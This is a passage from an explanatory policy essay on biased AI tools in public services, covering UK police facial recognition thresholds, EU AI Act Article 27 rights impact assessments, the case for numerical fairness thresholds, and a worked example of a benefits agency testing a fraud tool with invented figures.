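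Error rates could be higher in real use. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike much camera footage. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the one used in the test, so it is more likely to contain a stranger who looks like the person being searched for.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

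That fall in matches doesn't show how much the higher threshold harmed policing, because nobody has published how many of the missing matches were correct. In the laboratory test, most of them would have been false, but a strict threshold may also lose many correct matches when images are poor. The police could have followed up a sample of the lost leads and counted how many identified the right person. Without that figure, the claim of harm was too weak to justify restoring a known bias.

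The authorities refused to disclose the threshold in use. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the operational setting finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. The laboratory's test reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late 2025.

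The Home Office's main answer was that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked for an inspection. But the checks the police had relied on didn't always work. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know a match is only a lead, and some hadn't made enough further enquiries before acting on one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

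By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match. Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, and its *Summary* (2025) of tests on that algorithm reports settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. This is good news if the police use those settings, but the old software also had a setting with little measured bias. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government promises specific legal powers and duties, and an independent body that can enforce standards. Such a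 body could stop forces from lowering a threshold just to get more leads.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require some organisations that use high-risk systems, called deployers, to assess how a system could affect people's rights before they first use it. Deployers have this duty because the supplier can't know how a particular office will respond when the system raises a flag. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for new systems, although older tools in public bodies may have until August 2030.

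The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use most kinds of system listed in Annex III. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. The benefits agency must therefore do an assessment, but the furniture retailer doesn't have to. A public hospital probably doesn't need one for its sepsis alert, because medical devices are classed as high-risk through the separate product route, which Article 27 doesn't cover.

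A deployer has to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which people and groups the use is likely to affect
- what specific harm they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The agency must then notify the national market surveillance authority, usually by submitting a completed template. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) notes that the assessment is a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI* adds that the law encourages public bodies to consult affected groups and independent experts. But an agency could meet the formal duty without speaking to any applicants.

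The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) says assessments should aim mainly to prevent violations, and assessors should have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who has it. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist.

Amsterdam's experience suggests that even a serious assessment isn't enough. The city did one although the AI Act didn't require it, and consulted widely, but only found out that its model didn't work when it ran a pilot. An assessment can identify which groups to test and what harm to look for, but it can't predict the model's error rates.

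### The Commission's method for researchers

In May 2026 a team in the European Commission's research department issued a note by the law professor Alessandro Mantelero that sets out a method for assessing AI projects seeking EU research funding. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the note. It is not official EU guidance, but it follows the AI Act's approach and shows what a careful Article 27 assessment might look like. Mantelero had already set out the key elements of a template for such an assessment in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

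The assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, including how many people it could reach and how hard it would be to repair. The assessor doesn't turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. Researchers are also asked to look beyond data protection, because existing privacy assessments give little coverage to other rights.

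An assessor might rate the benefits tool like this, though another could reasonably disagree:

| Right | Likelihood of harm | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | High | High | Past investigations may have focused on some groups |
| Social assistance | Medium | Very high | A household could lose its home if payments stop |
| Privacy | Very high | Medium | Flagged applicants must hand over bank statements |
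| Effective remedy | High | High | Applicants can't see why the tool chose them |

Assessing each right separately shows which rights a safeguard protects. If the agency keeps paying applicants during an investigation, the risk to their right to social assistance falls sharply, but the use of their bank statements intrudes on their privacy as much as before. If the risks were averaged, that one improvement could make the whole tool look acceptable.

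The method depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. Mantelero told the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) in *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA* that very few people currently have the right expertise, though data protection officers could learn it. Until more people learn it, two agencies may rate the same tool differently.

### Should rights have numerical thresholds?

De Santis and Esposito, in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, want to connect each part of a rights assessment to something measurable. For non-discrimination, an assessor might compare how often a tool selects people from different groups or makes errors about them. The AI Act sets no numerical thresholds, but De Santis and Esposito read it as implying stricter performance standards as the possible impact on rights grows.

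The best argument for thresholds is that they limit the organisation that wants to use the tool. If an agency promises in advance to flag no more than 2 per cent of honest applicants in any group, it can't explain away a result of 5 per cent as easily as if it had promised only a "medium" risk. Outsiders can also check a number, and a court or journalist can use it to challenge the agency.

The opposing view is that rights protect people from this kind of calculation. The simple rule for expected gains and losses would set an agency's savings against the losses of households whose benefits it wrongly suspends, but the savings don't compensate those households. Agencies can also treat a threshold as permission. If the limit on the gap between groups is 20 per cent, an agency with a gap of 19 per cent may feel no need to reduce it.

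Measuring bias isn't enough to determine whether a use is discriminatory. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports on Hilde Weerts's work for the Dutch human rights institute, which concluded that regulators also have to consider the wider context. Police who search mainly for people from one neighbourhood may treat its residents unfairly even if their software is equally accurate for everyone.

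People who object to simply adding up benefits and harms still have to weigh them. EU law allows limits on most rights if the limits have a legal basis, serve a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate. Deciding whether a fraud check is proportionate means considering how much fraud it finds and how many honest people it burdens. But this legal test differs from simple addition because a large benefit can't make up for the lack of a legal basis or justify an intrusive method when a milder one would work.

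An assessor who uses only numerical thresholds can reject a tool that exceeds them, compare two versions and notice when performance gets worse, but can't decide whether the agency should be profiling applicants at all. Someone who rates each right without numbers can decide that and identify which right needs a safeguard. But they have no clear way to tell whether the safeguard has worked or how much testing is enough.

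Thresholds work better alongside a legal and ethical assessment if they can only rule a tool out. A tool that exceeds the limit fails, but one that stays within it still has to pass the assessment. This keeps the main advantage of numbers without treating a good score as permission to limit someone's rights.

### The benefits agency's decision

The agency should start with the legal questions, because answering them costs much less than running a pilot. It needs a lawful basis for profiling applicants and must consider less intrusive ways to reduce losses. Many wrong payments may come from honest mistakes on the form, which the agency could prevent by asking clearer questions or letting applicants correct a figure that doesn't match their tax records. If that works well enough, the agency doesn't need the fraud tool or a pilot.

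Suppose it doesn't. The agency next carries out a thorough audit of randomly chosen applications and runs the tool on them in shadow mode. It tries two settings and compares them with its caseworkers, who currently choose whom to investigate. These invented figures are for 300,000 applications a year, 6,000 of them fraudulent:

| | Frauds flagged | Honest applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, original setting | 4,800 | 29,400 |
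| Tool, stricter setting | 3,000 | 2,940 |
| Caseworkers | 2,100 | 8,400 |
| Random choice of 5,940 applications | 119 | 5,821 |

The original setting finds the most fraud, but the agency should reject it because it puts more than three times as many honest people under suspicion as the caseworkers do. The stricter setting misses half of all fraud but does better than the caseworkers in both columns, so the agency should examine it further.

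Before the audit, the agency and representatives of applicants agreed that it must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the tool flags fewer than 2 per cent of honest applicants in every group. They chose the groups together, including some, such as parents, that the agency might not have thought of. The sample must include enough people from each group to test this. The agency also reports how often a flag is right in each group, so that critics can see what the chosen measure leaves out.

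If the stricter setting passes, the agency can start a limited pilot. It should randomly assign some applications to the caseworkers' usual process so that it can compare the results with the model's. Amsterdam lost that comparison because its model replaced the usual process during the pilot. Payments continue during every investigation. The letter to a flagged applicant explains that software selected the application, which information led to the flag, and how to correct a mistake. Caseworkers must find their own evidence before reducing a payment, and the agency plants errors to test whether they catch them.

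The agency also decides in advance what would end the pilot, such as a group exceeding the 2 per cent limit or the tool doing no better than the caseworkers. If the agency adjusted the model for a group that exceeded the limit, it would have to test every group again on new applications, because Amsterdam's correction was followed by bias in the opposite direction.

The hardest case is when a group is too small for the audit to be conclusive. A hospital in that position could choose not to use its sepsis alert in the children's ward until it had better evidence. A benefits agency can't so easily exempt people of one nationality from its fraud tool, because treating them differently could be discrimination. It would have to leave the tool off for everyone while it collected more evidence, perhaps by sharing an audit with other agencies.
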